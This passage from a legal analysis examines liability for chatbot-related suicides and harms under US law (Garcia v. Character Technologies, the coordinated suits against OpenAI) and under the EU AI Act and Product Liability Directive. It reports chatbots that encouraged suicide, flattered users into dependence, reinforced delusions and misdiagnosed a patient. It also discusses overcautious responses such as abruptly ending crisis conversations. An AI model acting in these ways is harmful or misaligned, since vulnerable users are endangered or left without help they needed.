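In Florida, a company that sells a defective product can be liable for the harm the defect causes, even if the company was careful. This rule, strict liability, applies only to products, and Character Technologies argued that its app was a service.

American courts generally do not treat words, images and ideas as products. In earlier cases, families who blamed a violent death on a video game or on *Dungeons & Dragons* lost on this point. But a Florida court had treated the Lyft app as a product when an injured man claimed its design had distracted a driver, because he objected to how the app worked, not to any idea in it.

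Judge Anne Conway applied the same distinction to Character.AI. She held that the app was a product for claims arising from defects in the app, but not for claims arising from ideas or expressions within it. Some of Garcia's complaints concerned design choices. Garcia alleged that the app did not check ages, had no way to report a problem, did not let users exclude indecent content, and gave its characters human mannerisms such as stuttering. Her complaints about what the characters wrote about sex and suicide were closer to content. Conway reasoned that the alleged design defects had made the harmful conversations possible.

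A missing age check or crisis banner falls clearly on the design side, so the distinction works well for product safeguards. Trained safeguards are harder to classify. A company's training decisions can make a model more likely to encourage a suicidal user, which sounds like a design defect, but the evidence would be the model's words. The order does not settle how a court should treat a claim based only on those words.

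Garcia also claimed negligence, which requires that the defendant owed a duty of care. Conway found no authority for comparing the companies to a hospital, which has a duty to a patient in its custody. But she accepted a more general argument: the companies had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app and were able to control that risk, so they had a duty to reduce it or see that someone took sufficient precautions. An API provider could face the same argument, since it controls the weights and can foresee that some users will be suicidal.

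### The free speech defence

The defendants argued that the First Amendment barred every claim. Conway agreed that Character Technologies could assert its users' right to receive speech, much as the US Supreme Court had let a beer seller assert its customers' rights. But she was "not prepared" to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech.

The companies had compared the characters to those in video games, which the First Amendment protects. Conway thought they had not explained why words strung together by a language model express anything. She drew on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who asked whether a human makes an expressive choice when a platform leaves the decision to an AI tool.

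Conway postponed this question and did not decide it against the companies, as Character.AI pointed out in a statement quoted by Futurism. Another court could hold that chatbot output is speech and still allow a claim about missing age checks. The order does not discuss Section 230, the law that protects online services from liability for what other people post, so it is no precedent on that point. *AI in Health Care*, a 2026 briefing from the law firm ArentFox Schiff, nevertheless states that the ruling also rejected a Section 230 defence.

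### Why Google stayed in the case

Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed Character.AI. Garcia replied that Google had supplied a component of the app. She alleged that engineers had invented and first built the underlying model at Google, that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology, and that the app needed Google's specialised chips and cloud services to run.

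Conway found Garcia's allegations sufficient for a claim that Google had made a component and taken a substantial part in building it into the app. The claim would have failed if Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to a model Google had described publicly, but Garcia alleged that Google was much more closely involved.

A second claim, that Google aided and abetted Character Technologies, also survived. It required that Google actually knew about the wrongdoing and gave substantial help. Garcia cited internal Google research on the dangers of Google's own chatbot model, LaMDA. The Supreme Court had refused to treat Twitter accounts, which were offered to everyone, including terrorists, as substantial help. Conway contrasted those accounts with Google's services, which Garcia said were tailored to Character Technologies.

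Character Technologies had closer ties to Google than an ordinary API customer would. Its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had worked on LaMDA at Google before leaving in 2021. Google later provided the company with cloud services in return for a note it could convert into shares. In August 2024, Google agreed to a $2.7 billion deal to license Character Technologies' model and rehired both founders. Goldman's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* calls the two companies' history complex. Google told Law360 (*Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*) that the companies were "entirely separate" and that it had not created any component of the app.

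The three-person company behind the homework app has none of these ties to its provider. It signed up with a credit card and gets the same model as everyone else. *Garcia* shows that a company further up the supply chain can be required to defend this kind of suit, but the case does not establish that selling API access alone makes a provider liable.

### The settlement and the bankruptcy

According to ArentFox Schiff, Character.AI and Google settled with five families, including Garcia's, in January 2026. Because of the settlement, no appeals court will review Judge Conway's reasoning in this case, and the legal questions remain open.

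In October Character.AI filed for bankruptcy. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). Along with the lawsuits, trouble earning revenue contributed to the bankruptcy, as Dupré (2026) reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. Disney agreed to pay $20 million to license Character.AI's intellectual property. Character.AI said it would keep operating while it looked for a buyer.

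A bankruptcy filing pauses most lawsuits against a company, and secured lenders are usually paid before people with injury claims. Insurance may cover part of a claim. Otherwise, a family that sues a bankrupt deployer may win but collect very little, so its lawyers have good reason to look for a solvent company further up the supply chain.

### The component-part rule

American courts have long had to decide when the maker of a part is liable for an accident with the whole machine. Many follow section 5 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics. The Restatement has force only where a state's courts adopt it. The Supreme Court of Tennessee did so in *Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation* (2001), which quotes the rule in full. The seller of a component is liable in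 either of two situations:

1. The component is defective in itself, and the defect causes the harm.
2. The seller takes a substantial part in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration makes the product defective, and that defect causes the harm.

Otherwise, the seller of a sound component is generally not liable for what others build with it. The Institute reasons that liability would force sellers to employ experts to check every customer's product, even though the customer is already responsible for it. A steel company, for example, would need experts on both bridges and scalpels.

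The situation in *Davis* resembles that of a helpline switching off a safeguard. Komatsu made metal presses with a "light curtain", a beam that stopped the production line when something interrupted the light. Sharp, which made microwave ovens, put a robot inside the protected area of one press, so the line could run only with that curtain off. A worker, McArthur Davis, reached in to remove scrap, a colleague restarted the line, and the press crushed Davis's hand. The federal trial court ruled for Komatsu because the press had not been unreasonably dangerous when it left the factory. An appeals court then asked the Tennessee Supreme Court whether state law included the component rule, and it said yes.

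The rule has exceptions. *The Buck Stops Here*, an older article in the *Florida Bar Journal*, argues that Florida should adopt section 5 but accepts that a supplier may still be liable if it knows much more about a danger than the product's maker does. Courts have also held suppliers liable for components with only one use. A general language model has thousands of uses, but a model trained and sold only for therapy apps might count as a single-use component.

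### A helpline in two versions

Suppose the imaginary helpline runs its bot on a provider's model, and a user dies after talking to the bot. In the first version, the charity's sensible system prompt told the bot to ask about suicidal thoughts, keep talking and give the crisis line number, but the model encouraged the user to die.

The family would probably argue that the model's design was defective. Under the Restatement, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product is not reasonably safe without it. Some states instead consider whether the product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. One terrible reply would not by itself prove a design defect, because every model sometimes fails. The family would have a better case if other models available at the time handled the same conversation well, or if the provider's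 tests had shown the fault before release.

The provider would reply that the charity had chosen an unsuitable model and should have tested it. Thompson Coe's *Component Suppliers* quotes the Institute's comment that the seller need not warn a "sophisticated buyer" that a component is unsuited to the buyer's special purpose. A charity that can't inspect the weights or afford 156,000 test conversations probably isn't sophisticated in the way that a carmaker buying seats is. The provider has the weights, the test results and the experts, so the exception for superior knowledge could well apply.

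The family could sue the charity too. A company that sells a finished product is usually responsible for defective parts in it, even if another company made them. Strict liability covers commercial sellers, so it might not apply to a charity's free service. The charity could still be liable for negligence if it launched the bot without testing it.

In the second version, the charity told the bot never to mention other services, because it wanted people to stay in the chat. A user wrote at three in the morning, after the charity's own counsellors had gone home at midnight. The bot gave sympathy but no phone number, although the same model would have offered one under almost any other prompt. The charity's prompt did to the model's safeguard what the robot did to the light curtain. That puts the charity in Sharp's position, so the family's best case is against the charity.

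The comparison with *Davis* is imperfect, though. Komatsu could not watch the press after selling it, whereas the provider runs the model on its own servers and receives the prompt with every message. It could train the model to ignore an instruction to switch off crisis referral. The family might therefore argue that the model was defective because a prompt could switch off referral at all. The provider would answer that some crisis services have good reason to replace the number with a transfer to their own staff. That answer is weaker if the provider could have let a prompt replace the number but not remove it, the condition suggested earlier for OpenAI's defaults. A court could call this condition a reasonable alternative design.

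The second part of section 5 would matter if the provider's engineers had helped to design the bot. According to the Institute's comments, which the Supreme Court of Tennessee quotes, technical advice alone does not count as substantial participation, but adapting a component for a particular product or playing a major role in choosing the component may.

This gives providers a bad incentive. A provider that reviews a helpline's prompt, recommends a model for it and adjusts that model for suicidal callers makes the bot safer, but exposes itself to more liability than a provider that sells access without asking how it will be used. Courts or legislatures could correct this by establishing that a safety review alone does not count as participation. Otherwise, providers' lawyers might object to the prior reviews suggested earlier for toys and crisis services.

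### The lawsuits over ChatGPT

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, filed the first wrongful-death suit against OpenAI in August 2025. According to ArentFox Schiff, they allege that GPT-4o made their son dependent on it through its memory, flattery and a design that rewarded engagement, and that its safeguards failed to respond to his suicidal thoughts.

OpenAI is both the provider and the deployer of ChatGPT, so the Raines do not have to prove which of two companies was at fault. If a missing alert, a bad system prompt and poor training all contributed, OpenAI was responsible for all three. A family suing over an app built on another company's model would have to show which company was responsible for each failure, and might need records from both.

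In February 2026 the Superior Court in San Francisco coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information about harming themselves. Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the plaintiffs, explains in its *Case Update* that the suits came from several counties and raised common questions. Coordination lets one court manage the steps before trial, but does not mean that the court considers the claims strong.

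Plaintiffs kept filing new suits. In *Winters v. OpenAI*, filed in July and since added to the coordinated proceeding, a pastor alleges that GPT-4o misdiagnosed him and reassured him about symptoms that preceded a near-fatal blood clot in the lung. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits, including one over the death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib, whose family alleges that months of philosophical conversation with ChatGPT persuaded him that life was suffering. The organisation expected all three to join the proceeding.

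OpenAI is also defending a suit in a Florida federal court over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. This defence would be harder to make in a suicide case where the user had stated their intentions to the chatbot.

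The California cases could matter to API customers, although none of the claims described here concerns another company's app. GPT-4o was also the default model in the Kumma teddy bear. If a jury found that OpenAI had trained GPT-4o badly, someone harmed by a wrapper on the same weights could make a similar argument under the first part of section 5. If the jury blamed only ChatGPT's memory feature, that finding would do little to help someone suing over a wrapper without one. Lawyers for both sides should want the jury to specify which part of ChatGPT was defective.

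### Who pays under the API contracts

A deployer accepts the provider's terms when it signs up. The table compares the May 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement with Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*. Indemnifying someone means promising to pay the costs of a claim against them.

| Term | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether replies suit the app | The customer | The customer, including whether a person should review them |
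| Promise about the quality of replies | None; the service must match its documentation | None |
| Claims for which the provider indemnifies the customer | Intellectual property | Intellectual property |
| Claims for which the customer indemnifies the provider | Those related to its app, its content or a breach of the agreement | Those related to inputs, or to use that breaks the usage policy or certain other terms |
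| Limit on either side's other liability | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | The same |

The limit does not apply to indemnities, so the contract is very one-sided for a small deployer. Suppose the helpline charity pays OpenAI $500 a month, and a bereaved family wins $3 million from OpenAI over the charity's bot. OpenAI can ask the charity to reimburse it for the $3 million and its legal costs, because the claim concerns the charity's app. If the charity sues OpenAI for supplying a faulty model, it can normally recover no more than a year's fees, $6,000. The limit does not cover gross negligence, but that is hard to prove.

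Anthropic's indemnity does not mention the customer's app, so it looks narrower, but Anthropic defines "inputs" as everything the customer or its users submit, including the system prompt. In the second version of the helpline story, the claim would clearly relate to an input, the instruction that switched off referral. In the first version, Anthropic could argue that any harmful reply relates to the message that prompted it, while the charity would answer that the family's complaint is about the output. Anthropic gives up the indemnity to the extent that a claim arises from its own breach of the agreement, violation of the law or wilful misconduct.

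OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) add that its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition. The company could cite this if a therapy app failed. But manufacturers usually have to consider foreseeable uses as well as intended ones, and OpenAI has published an estimate of how many people show signs of being suicidal in ChatGPT each week.

None of these terms binds the injured user, who never agreed to them. American law lets a person harmed by a defective product sue its maker even without a contract between them. The API contract only determines which company must reimburse the other after the family's lawsuit. Users may have accepted the app's own terms, but children can usually cancel their contracts. Garcia, for example, repudiated any agreement between her son and Character Technologies.

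An indemnity also protects a provider only up to the amount the indemnifying company can pay. The charity in the example does not have $3 million, so OpenAI would bear most of the loss despite the indemnity. A provider that relies on indemnities from small companies should probably ask them for proof of insurance, as landlords and hospitals commonly do with their contractors.

### AB 316 and the AI LEAD Act

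Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It can still dispute causation, argue that it could not foresee the harm, or blame another person or company. In the helpline case, the provider and the charity could each argue that the other was at fault, but neither could avoid liability by arguing that the model acted autonomously. AB 316 does not create a new right to sue, and a family would still have to prove negligence or a defect.

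The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would go further by treating AI systems as products under federal law. This would answer the first question in *Garcia* in every state. The EU has done the same by including software in its product liability rules. Under the bill, developers could be liable for defective designs and inadequate warnings, and deployers could take on a developer's liability if they substantially modified a system. A court would have to decide whether a system prompt that turned off crisis referral was a substantial modification. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

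### Would more liability make chatbots safer?

The case for holding providers liable is that only they can correct a fault the model learned in training for every app at once. If only deployers are liable, the provider pays nothing for harm it was best able to prevent, and many deployers can't pay damages. Market pressure on providers is weak because a parent who buys a talking toy may not know which model it uses.

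Miers and Yeh argue in *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem* that liability would make chatbots worse at helping people. They note that nearly half of Americans with a known mental health condition never seek help, some because they fear shame, damage to their careers or a visit from the police. Many of them will talk to a chatbot. If providers can be liable whenever a suicide follows a conversation, Miers and Yeh expect chatbots to recite the 988 number at the first sign of distress or end the chat. They want lawmakers to fund better tools for detecting suicide risk and to consider shielding companies from liability.

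Their evidence that chatbots help is suggestive but not strong. They cite a study of more than 1,000 users of the companion app Replika, 30 of whom said it had helped them avoid suicide, and a survey in which over 92% of young people who had used chatbots for mental health advice found it helpful. Both rely on users' own judgements, and users also gave good ratings to the flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had to withdraw.

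They also describe a stricter legal standard than the one in *Garcia*. Judge Conway did not require companies to prevent every suicide, and under the Restatement a plaintiff must show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer. A provider whose model lets users talk, follows up with questions and refers them to help should therefore have a good defence. But even a successful defence costs money, and a cautious company may change its product long before a judge explains what the law requires.

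Some evidence supports Miers and Yeh's claim about the pressure. The plaintiff in *Winters* wants the court to make ChatGPT end conversations automatically in health emergencies. ArentFox Schiff, which does not represent him, advises AI developers to consider "hard termination for high-risk health interactions". Character.AI stopped under-18s from holding open-ended chats in November 2025, while several families were suing it. That may have been right for a companion app with romantic characters, but it is the sort of withdrawal Miers and Yeh predict.

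Within about two months of the Raine suit, OpenAI had instead retrained ChatGPT to respond better to distress without ending the conversation. The suit was not the only reason, because OpenAI had begun some of this work earlier and was also under pressure from the press and politicians. Still, a company facing a wrongful-death claim can evidently respond without making its chatbot refuse to talk.

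The more serious problem is that companies are likely to be sued for only some of the harm. A family may sue if they find a transcript in which a chatbot encouraged a suicide. But if the chatbot ended the chat and the person died a week later, the transcript may contain nothing that would lead a lawyer to take the case, even if continuing would have saved them. Providers therefore have a financial reason to end these conversations rather than make a risky attempt to help. A complete exemption from liability would remove this incentive, but it would also protect a company that knowingly sold a model that encouraged suicide.

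A narrower rule could avoid both results. Providers would remain liable when a model encouraged suicide or explained how to do it. They would be protected when a model followed a recognised approach such as QPR, even if the user later died. Ending a conversation abruptly would not qualify. Someone would have to decide which approaches count, and clinicians disagree about some of them, but courts already face similar disagreements when patients sue doctors.

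Researchers could test the main prediction without waiting for a verdict. They could send the same crisis conversations to model versions from before and after the important lawsuits, then count how often each version ended the chat, gave only a phone number, asked a useful question or encouraged harm. About 380 conversations per version would be enough to detect a rise from 2% to 6% in the share of chats the model ended. Researchers would need to run any tests on GPT-4o before 14 January 2027, when OpenAI will close its remaining snapshots of that model.

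New models differ from old ones for many reasons, so the researchers would need a comparison, such as companies that nobody had sued or the API versions of ChatGPT's models. If shutdowns rose mainly in the products that attracted lawsuits, the result would support Miers and Yeh. If encouragement of suicide fell in those products and useful questions became more common, the result would support liability.

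Learning whether either change saved lives would be much harder. If 3.5% of high-risk users would otherwise die by suicide within two years, in line with Litman's estimate, a study would need about 20,000 such people in each group to detect a fall to 3%. A more practical study would measure whether users reached a counsellor, told someone they trusted, or came back to the chat after the model mentioned a helpline. If many simply left, providers would have a strong reason to change how their models offer help, whatever the courts decide about *Winters*.

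## The EU's AI Act and Product Liability Directive: duties along the supply chain

American courts have not yet decided whether a company that sells API access must compensate people harmed by its customers' apps. The European Union has answered much of this question in legislation. The AI Act of 2024 gives companies duties that apply before any harm occurs, and a new Product Liability Directive determines who must compensate people who are harmed.

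Suppose an eight-person firm in Leipzig starts selling a therapy app to German consumers in January 2027. It advertises the app as a treatment for mild depression. The app sends users' messages through an API to a model that an American company trained.

### Who counts as a provider

Under the AI Act, the firm is a provider because it sells an AI system under its own name. The American company is also a provider, but of a "general-purpose AI model". The Act reserves "deployer" for people and organisations that use an AI system in their work, such as a clinic that gives the app to its patients. The Directive uses a different set of terms.

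| | AI Act | Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
| American company that trained the model | Provider of a general-purpose AI model | Manufacturer of a component |
| Firm in Leipzig | Provider of an AI system | Manufacturer of the product |
| Clinic that uses the app with patients | Deployer | Usually none |
| Person harmed by the app | No special name | Injured person |

If the firm reads a guide to the Act's duties for deployers, it will find a short list of the clinic's duties and may overlook its own.

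### What the model company must hand over

Article 53 of the AI Act requires the model company to provide and update documentation for any firm that intends to build the model into an AI system. Annex XII lists the minimum contents, but the firm would learn little from most of them about how the model responds to a suicidal user.

| Annex XII item | What the firm could learn about a crisis |
|---|---|
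| Intended tasks and suitable kinds of AI system | Perhaps that the company does not recommend the model for therapy |
| Acceptable use policy | Which uses the company forbids |
| Release date, licence and software versions | Which version it is buying |
| Architecture and number of weights | Nothing useful |
| Formats and maximum length of inputs and outputs | How much of a long conversation the model can read |
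| Technical requirements for integration | How to connect the app, but not how to make it safe |
| Type, origin and selection of training data | Perhaps whether the model learned from counselling conversations |

Annex XII does not require the model company to give test results to the firm that sells the model to users. The company must record its testing and evaluation results in a separate file and show it on request to national authorities or the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. The 2026 amendments expanded the office's enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The office could therefore learn how often the model mishandled suicidal users even if the firm selling it to them had no access to those results.

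The firm can still ask the model company for more information. Article 53 also requires the model company to provide documentation that gives the firm a "good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. On any natural reading, a tendency to fail in long conversations about suicide is a limitation, although the model company may reply that it has covered everything in Annex XII. OpenAI and Anthropic have also signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which commits them to answer a firm's requests for further necessary information, normally within 14 days.

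The firm should use this promise to ask for the model's results in long crisis conversations and the conditions of those tests. The model's developer can withhold trade secrets, but it would struggle to argue that a failure rate is one. Anthropic's public system cards already contain some of these figures, so a firm that builds on Claude can learn more from them than from the documents the Act requires.

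Providers of the most powerful models have further duties. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, and the provider must then evaluate and reduce such risks. The code of practice singles out weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control over a model and harmful manipulation, but not suicide. But the Act's definition of systemic risk includes serious effects on public health, and more than a million ChatGPT users a week show signs of possible suicidal planning. The AI Office could reasonably ask providers to test for suicide risk too.

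### When a therapy app is high-risk

The AI Act's strictest duties for apps apply to high-risk systems. Their providers must manage foreseeable risks, test the systems, keep logs, allow for human oversight and report serious incidents. For a therapy app, managing foreseeable risks would have to include testing how it responds to suicidal users.

An app can become high-risk in two ways. The first, under Article 6(1), applies if the app is a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, and an outside body must assess that product before sale. Software for treating depression normally counts as a medical device, and most software of this kind needs an outside assessment, so the firm's app would probably qualify. Unlike Anthropic's exemption for wellness content, medical device law depends mainly on what the maker claims the app is for, so the app would probably not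 be a medical device if the firm advertised it only for relaxation and wellbeing.

An AI system can also be classified as high-risk under Annex III, a list of sensitive uses. The list includes systems that prioritise emergency calls or sort emergency patients by urgency, so a helpline bot that decides who can wait for a counsellor may fall under it. It also includes systems that infer emotions from biometric data such as a person's voice. Ordinary text-based therapy is not on the list. The law firm Paul, Weiss reports that the Commission published draft guidelines on classification around the time of the 2026 amendments.

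These amendments delayed the high-risk duties. According to the law firm Cooley, the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026 as Regulation 2026/1744, usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies, gives the new dates for the high-risk duties. The transparency duties in Article 50 kept their original date, according to the law firm COBALT.

| Duty | Applies from |
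|---|---|
| Model companies give documentation to firms | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models already on sale at the earlier date |
| Apps tell users that they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The firm can thus sell its app for about 19 months before the high-risk duties begin. Medical device law already requires risk management and clinical evidence for medical devices. A wellness app that attracts the same users needs little more than a notice that they are talking to an AI.

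The app might even avoid the duties after August 2028. The Act exempts high-risk systems put on the market before the rules apply, unless their design later changes significantly. But providers often retire API models within a year or two, so the firm will have to replace the one in its app, and a regulator could call that a significant change. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* explains that the Commission may also limit the Act's requirements where a sector's own law has similar ones. Medical devices are an obvious candidate for such limits.

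### Changing the purpose of a system

The firm is a provider from the start, but Article 25 also treats some companies that did not build the system as providers. Suppose the firm had sold a wellness app, and a chain of clinics began to offer it as a treatment for depression. The chain would become the app's provider, with all of a provider's duties, because it had changed the app's intended purpose in a way that made it high-risk. The firm would no longer be the provider of that version, but it would have to cooperate with the chain and supply the necessary information and technical access.

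The firm can avoid the duty to cooperate by stating clearly that nobody may turn its app into a high-risk system. This is fair to the maker of a relaxation app, but the clinics would then have to prove that the software is safe, and its maker would not have to help them.

A model company's terms may likewise exclude high-risk uses. OpenAI's disclaimer about diagnosis and treatment comes close to excluding therapy apps. Such a clause does not remove the right of the firm building the app to documentation under Article 53, because the exemption in Article 25 concerns AI systems that someone else repurposes.

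But Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its suppliers on information and technical access, and a model company that forbids the use is unlikely to sign one. Without that agreement, the firm would have to find another model or break its contract and, from 2028, the law.

If the model company has clearly excluded the whole EU market and the firm sells an app there anyway, the firm also counts as the model's provider under the Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models. It would then have to provide documentation on a model whose internals it had never seen.

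### When fine-tuning makes a new model provider

Under the same guidelines, a firm that fine-tunes a model becomes the provider of the modified model if the fine-tuning takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the firm can't find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the threshold for that type of model. For a model with systemic risk, this is a third of 10^25 calculations, or about 3.3 × 10^24. The firm's duties as provider cover only its own changes.

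A small firm will never reach this. Training takes roughly six calculations for each weight and each token. Suppose the model has 100 billion weights, and the firm trains it three times over on 1,000 coaching conversations of 2,000 tokens each:

6 × 100 billion × 6 million = 3.6 × 10^18

The computing-power threshold is nearly a million times higher. Yet fine-tuning on a thousand cheerful conversations could weaken the model's response to a suicidal user. Computing power is easy for companies to measure, and using it as the threshold spares small firms a great deal of paperwork, but it doesn't show whether the fine-tuned model is still safe. For a high-risk app, the firm's own risk management would have to cover the effects of fine-tuning, but not before August 2028.

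### Is a harmful reply a defective product?

Suppose that one night in January, after two hours of conversation, a user writes that her children would be better off without her, and the app generates a reply that affirms this. She attempts suicide and survives, and her doctors diagnose post-traumatic stress disorder.

The *Directive on liability for defective products* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2024) applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so it covers the firm's app. EU directives work through national laws. The Bundestag, the German parliament, scheduled its vote on Germany's version for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*). Nicolas (2026) reports in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that the Bundestag passed the law, which takes effect on 9 December and is Germany's first comprehensive revision of these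 rules since 1989. Article 3 of the Directive generally bars countries from making their versions stricter or more lenient, so the Directive's articles are a good guide to German law.

The Directive, like Florida law, makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products. Article 4 counts software as a product, and the introduction clarifies that this includes software used over the internet. The Directive therefore settles whether software is a product, a point on which Garcia had to persuade a Florida judge.

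But the introduction also excludes information, such as the contents of an e-book, and the firm may argue that the app's reply was only information. In *VI v Krone* (2021), decided under the old directive, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a harmful health tip printed in a newspaper did not make the newspaper a defective product. The newspaper had printed hours instead of minutes as the time to leave grated horseradish on the skin.

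The user can answer that a newspaper prints the same words for everyone, whereas the app generated this reply from her own messages. The Directive's introduction states that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm that behaviour causes. She would probably win this point, but no court has yet decided it for a chatbot.

Article 6 of the Product Liability Directive covers death and personal injury, including "medically recognised damage to psychological health". A diagnosis of post-traumatic stress disorder should meet this test, but a frightening night without lasting illness would not. If the user had died, her family could claim funeral costs and lost financial support. German courts have treated about €10,000 as a guide figure for a close relative's grief, so a German family can't expect damages as large as those awarded in the United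 States. The threat of damages may therefore do less to change a large company's behaviour than it does there.

The app is defective under Article 7 if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. A court must consider foreseeable use and the needs of the intended users, which for an app that treats depression include use by people with suicidal thoughts and the needs of those people. A warning that the app is no substitute for a therapist would not be enough, because warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe. A claimant could cite a competitor's better test scores, but she would need other evidence too, because the existence of a safer model does not by itself make this one defective.

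### Getting the evidence

The user has a transcript of her conversation, the firm has the system prompt, and the model company has the test results. Once she has shown that her claim is plausible, Article 9 of the Product Liability Directive lets the court order the companies she is suing to disclose relevant evidence they hold. A company may even have to compile a new document from its records. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets.

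She should sue both companies, because the Directive does not regulate disclosure by companies outside the case. The firm can disclose only what it has, and it may never have received the model's crisis test results, since Annex XII does not require them.

She must still prove the defect, the harm and the connection between them, but Article 10 lets a court presume some of this:

1. A company that fails to disclose relevant evidence faces a presumption that its product is defective.
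2. The same applies if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm.
3. It also applies if an "obvious malfunction" caused the harm during foreseeable use.
4. If proof would be excessively difficult because of technical complexity, she need only show that a defect, or its causal role, is likely.

The companies can try to rebut each presumption. The third, which covers malfunctions, is promising for the user. The Directive gives the example of a glass bottle that explodes, and a therapy app that agrees that a mother should be dead is also doing something no one intended. The model company would reply that one bad answer is not a malfunction. If the court accepts this, the user can still rely on the fourth presumption, which would not require her to explain how the model works.

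Causation will be harder to prove, because most suicide attempts have several causes. The companies may point to her illness, her divorce or her decision to stop taking medication. The timing of the reply and expert evidence about her condition that evening would help her. The companies might also argue that she was at fault, since Article 13 allows a court to reduce damages on that ground. It would be perverse to count her illness as fault when the firm claimed to treat it.

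### Who pays, and who can recover the money

Article 8 of the Product Liability Directive makes both the manufacturer of a product and the manufacturer of a defective component liable. Under Article 12 they are liable jointly and severally, so the user can collect the full amount from either one, including from the model company if the firm is bankrupt. If she cannot easily sue in America, she may also have a claim against the model company's authorised representative in the EU, if it has one.

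This resembles the first half of the American component-part rule, but the defence differs. Under Article 11(1)(f), a component maker is not liable if the defect comes from the product's design or from instructions the product's manufacturer gave the component maker. If the firm's system prompt told the model to agree with whatever users said, the model company could use this defence, but it would have to prove that the prompt caused the reply. It could test this by running the same conversation many times with and without the instruction.

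If the model company first offered the model in Europe in October 2026, it could argue that the old law, which did not clearly cover software, applies to the model even though the app went on sale the following January. Later updates might defeat that argument, because the Directive treats a substantially modified product as new. If the model stayed the same, the court would find it difficult to decide which law applies.

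Suppose a court awards the user €150,000 and the user collects it from the firm. If the fault was in the model, Article 14 lets the firm seek the money from the model company, but only in accordance with national law. The liability limit in the API contract may leave the firm with most of the loss. If the user collects from the model company instead, the contract's indemnity may require the firm to reimburse it. Article 15 voids contract terms that limit the companies' liability to the user, but it does not protect the firm from the model company.

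Article 12(2) of the Directive lets a small software company protect itself by contract. A manufacturer that uses the company's software as a component can agree not to recover from it any compensation the manufacturer pays for defects in that software. Legislators evidently had in mind a small supplier and a large customer, such as a start-up that writes software for a carmaker. With language models, the supplier is usually the larger company, and the small firm that builds the app gets no comparable protection. A better rule would prevent a large model company from using its standard terms to pass the cost of its own defects to a small customer.

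### The same reply under both laws

The result depends on why the app agreed with the user. The table leaves out medical device law and assumes that a court accepts the reply as evidence of a defect.

| Cause of the reply | AI Act in January 2027 | Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
| The model failed despite a sensible prompt | Probably no breach, unless the model company left a known limitation out of its documents | Firm and model company both liable |
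| The firm's prompt told the model to agree with users | Probably no breach | Firm liable; model company has a defence |
| The firm's fine-tuning weakened the model | No new duties below the one-third threshold | Firm liable; model company perhaps liable too |
| The model company changed the model without notice | Breach if it did not update its documents | Both liable if the change made the model defective |

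The third row is uncertain because the outcome depends on who controls the fine-tuning. Under Article 4, a manufacturer keeps control of its product when it authorises someone else to modify it. A model company that runs a fine-tuning service on its own servers seems to do that, so it might share liability for a model that its customer weakened. The company would be in a much stronger position to avoid liability if the firm had downloaded the weights and altered them without the company's involvement.

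Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the product went on sale (fourth row). Article 11(2) removes this defence when the defect comes from a software update within their control. If Tessa had run in Germany under these rules, Cass could not have defended itself by showing that the chatbot was safe before the upgrade.

In three of the four rows, the AI Act may have required nothing that would have prevented the reply. The Act's delay also weakens the Directive, because a claimant can benefit from the presumption about broken safety rules only if those rules applied. Until August 2028, she can't rely on the AI Act's requirements for risk management and logs in medical devices, and would have to show a breach of medical device law instead.

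A claim over an app that simply ends the conversation will be hard to win in Germany too. The Directive may help claimants somewhat more than American law, because Article 7 requires a court to consider whether a product meant to prevent harm failed to do so. The Directive's introduction compares such products to smoke alarms. The comparison would fit if the firm advertised crisis detection and the app missed an explicit message about suicide. An app that never promised crisis detection would be harder to judge under this rule, which may therefore discourage firms from advertising a feature they ought to have.

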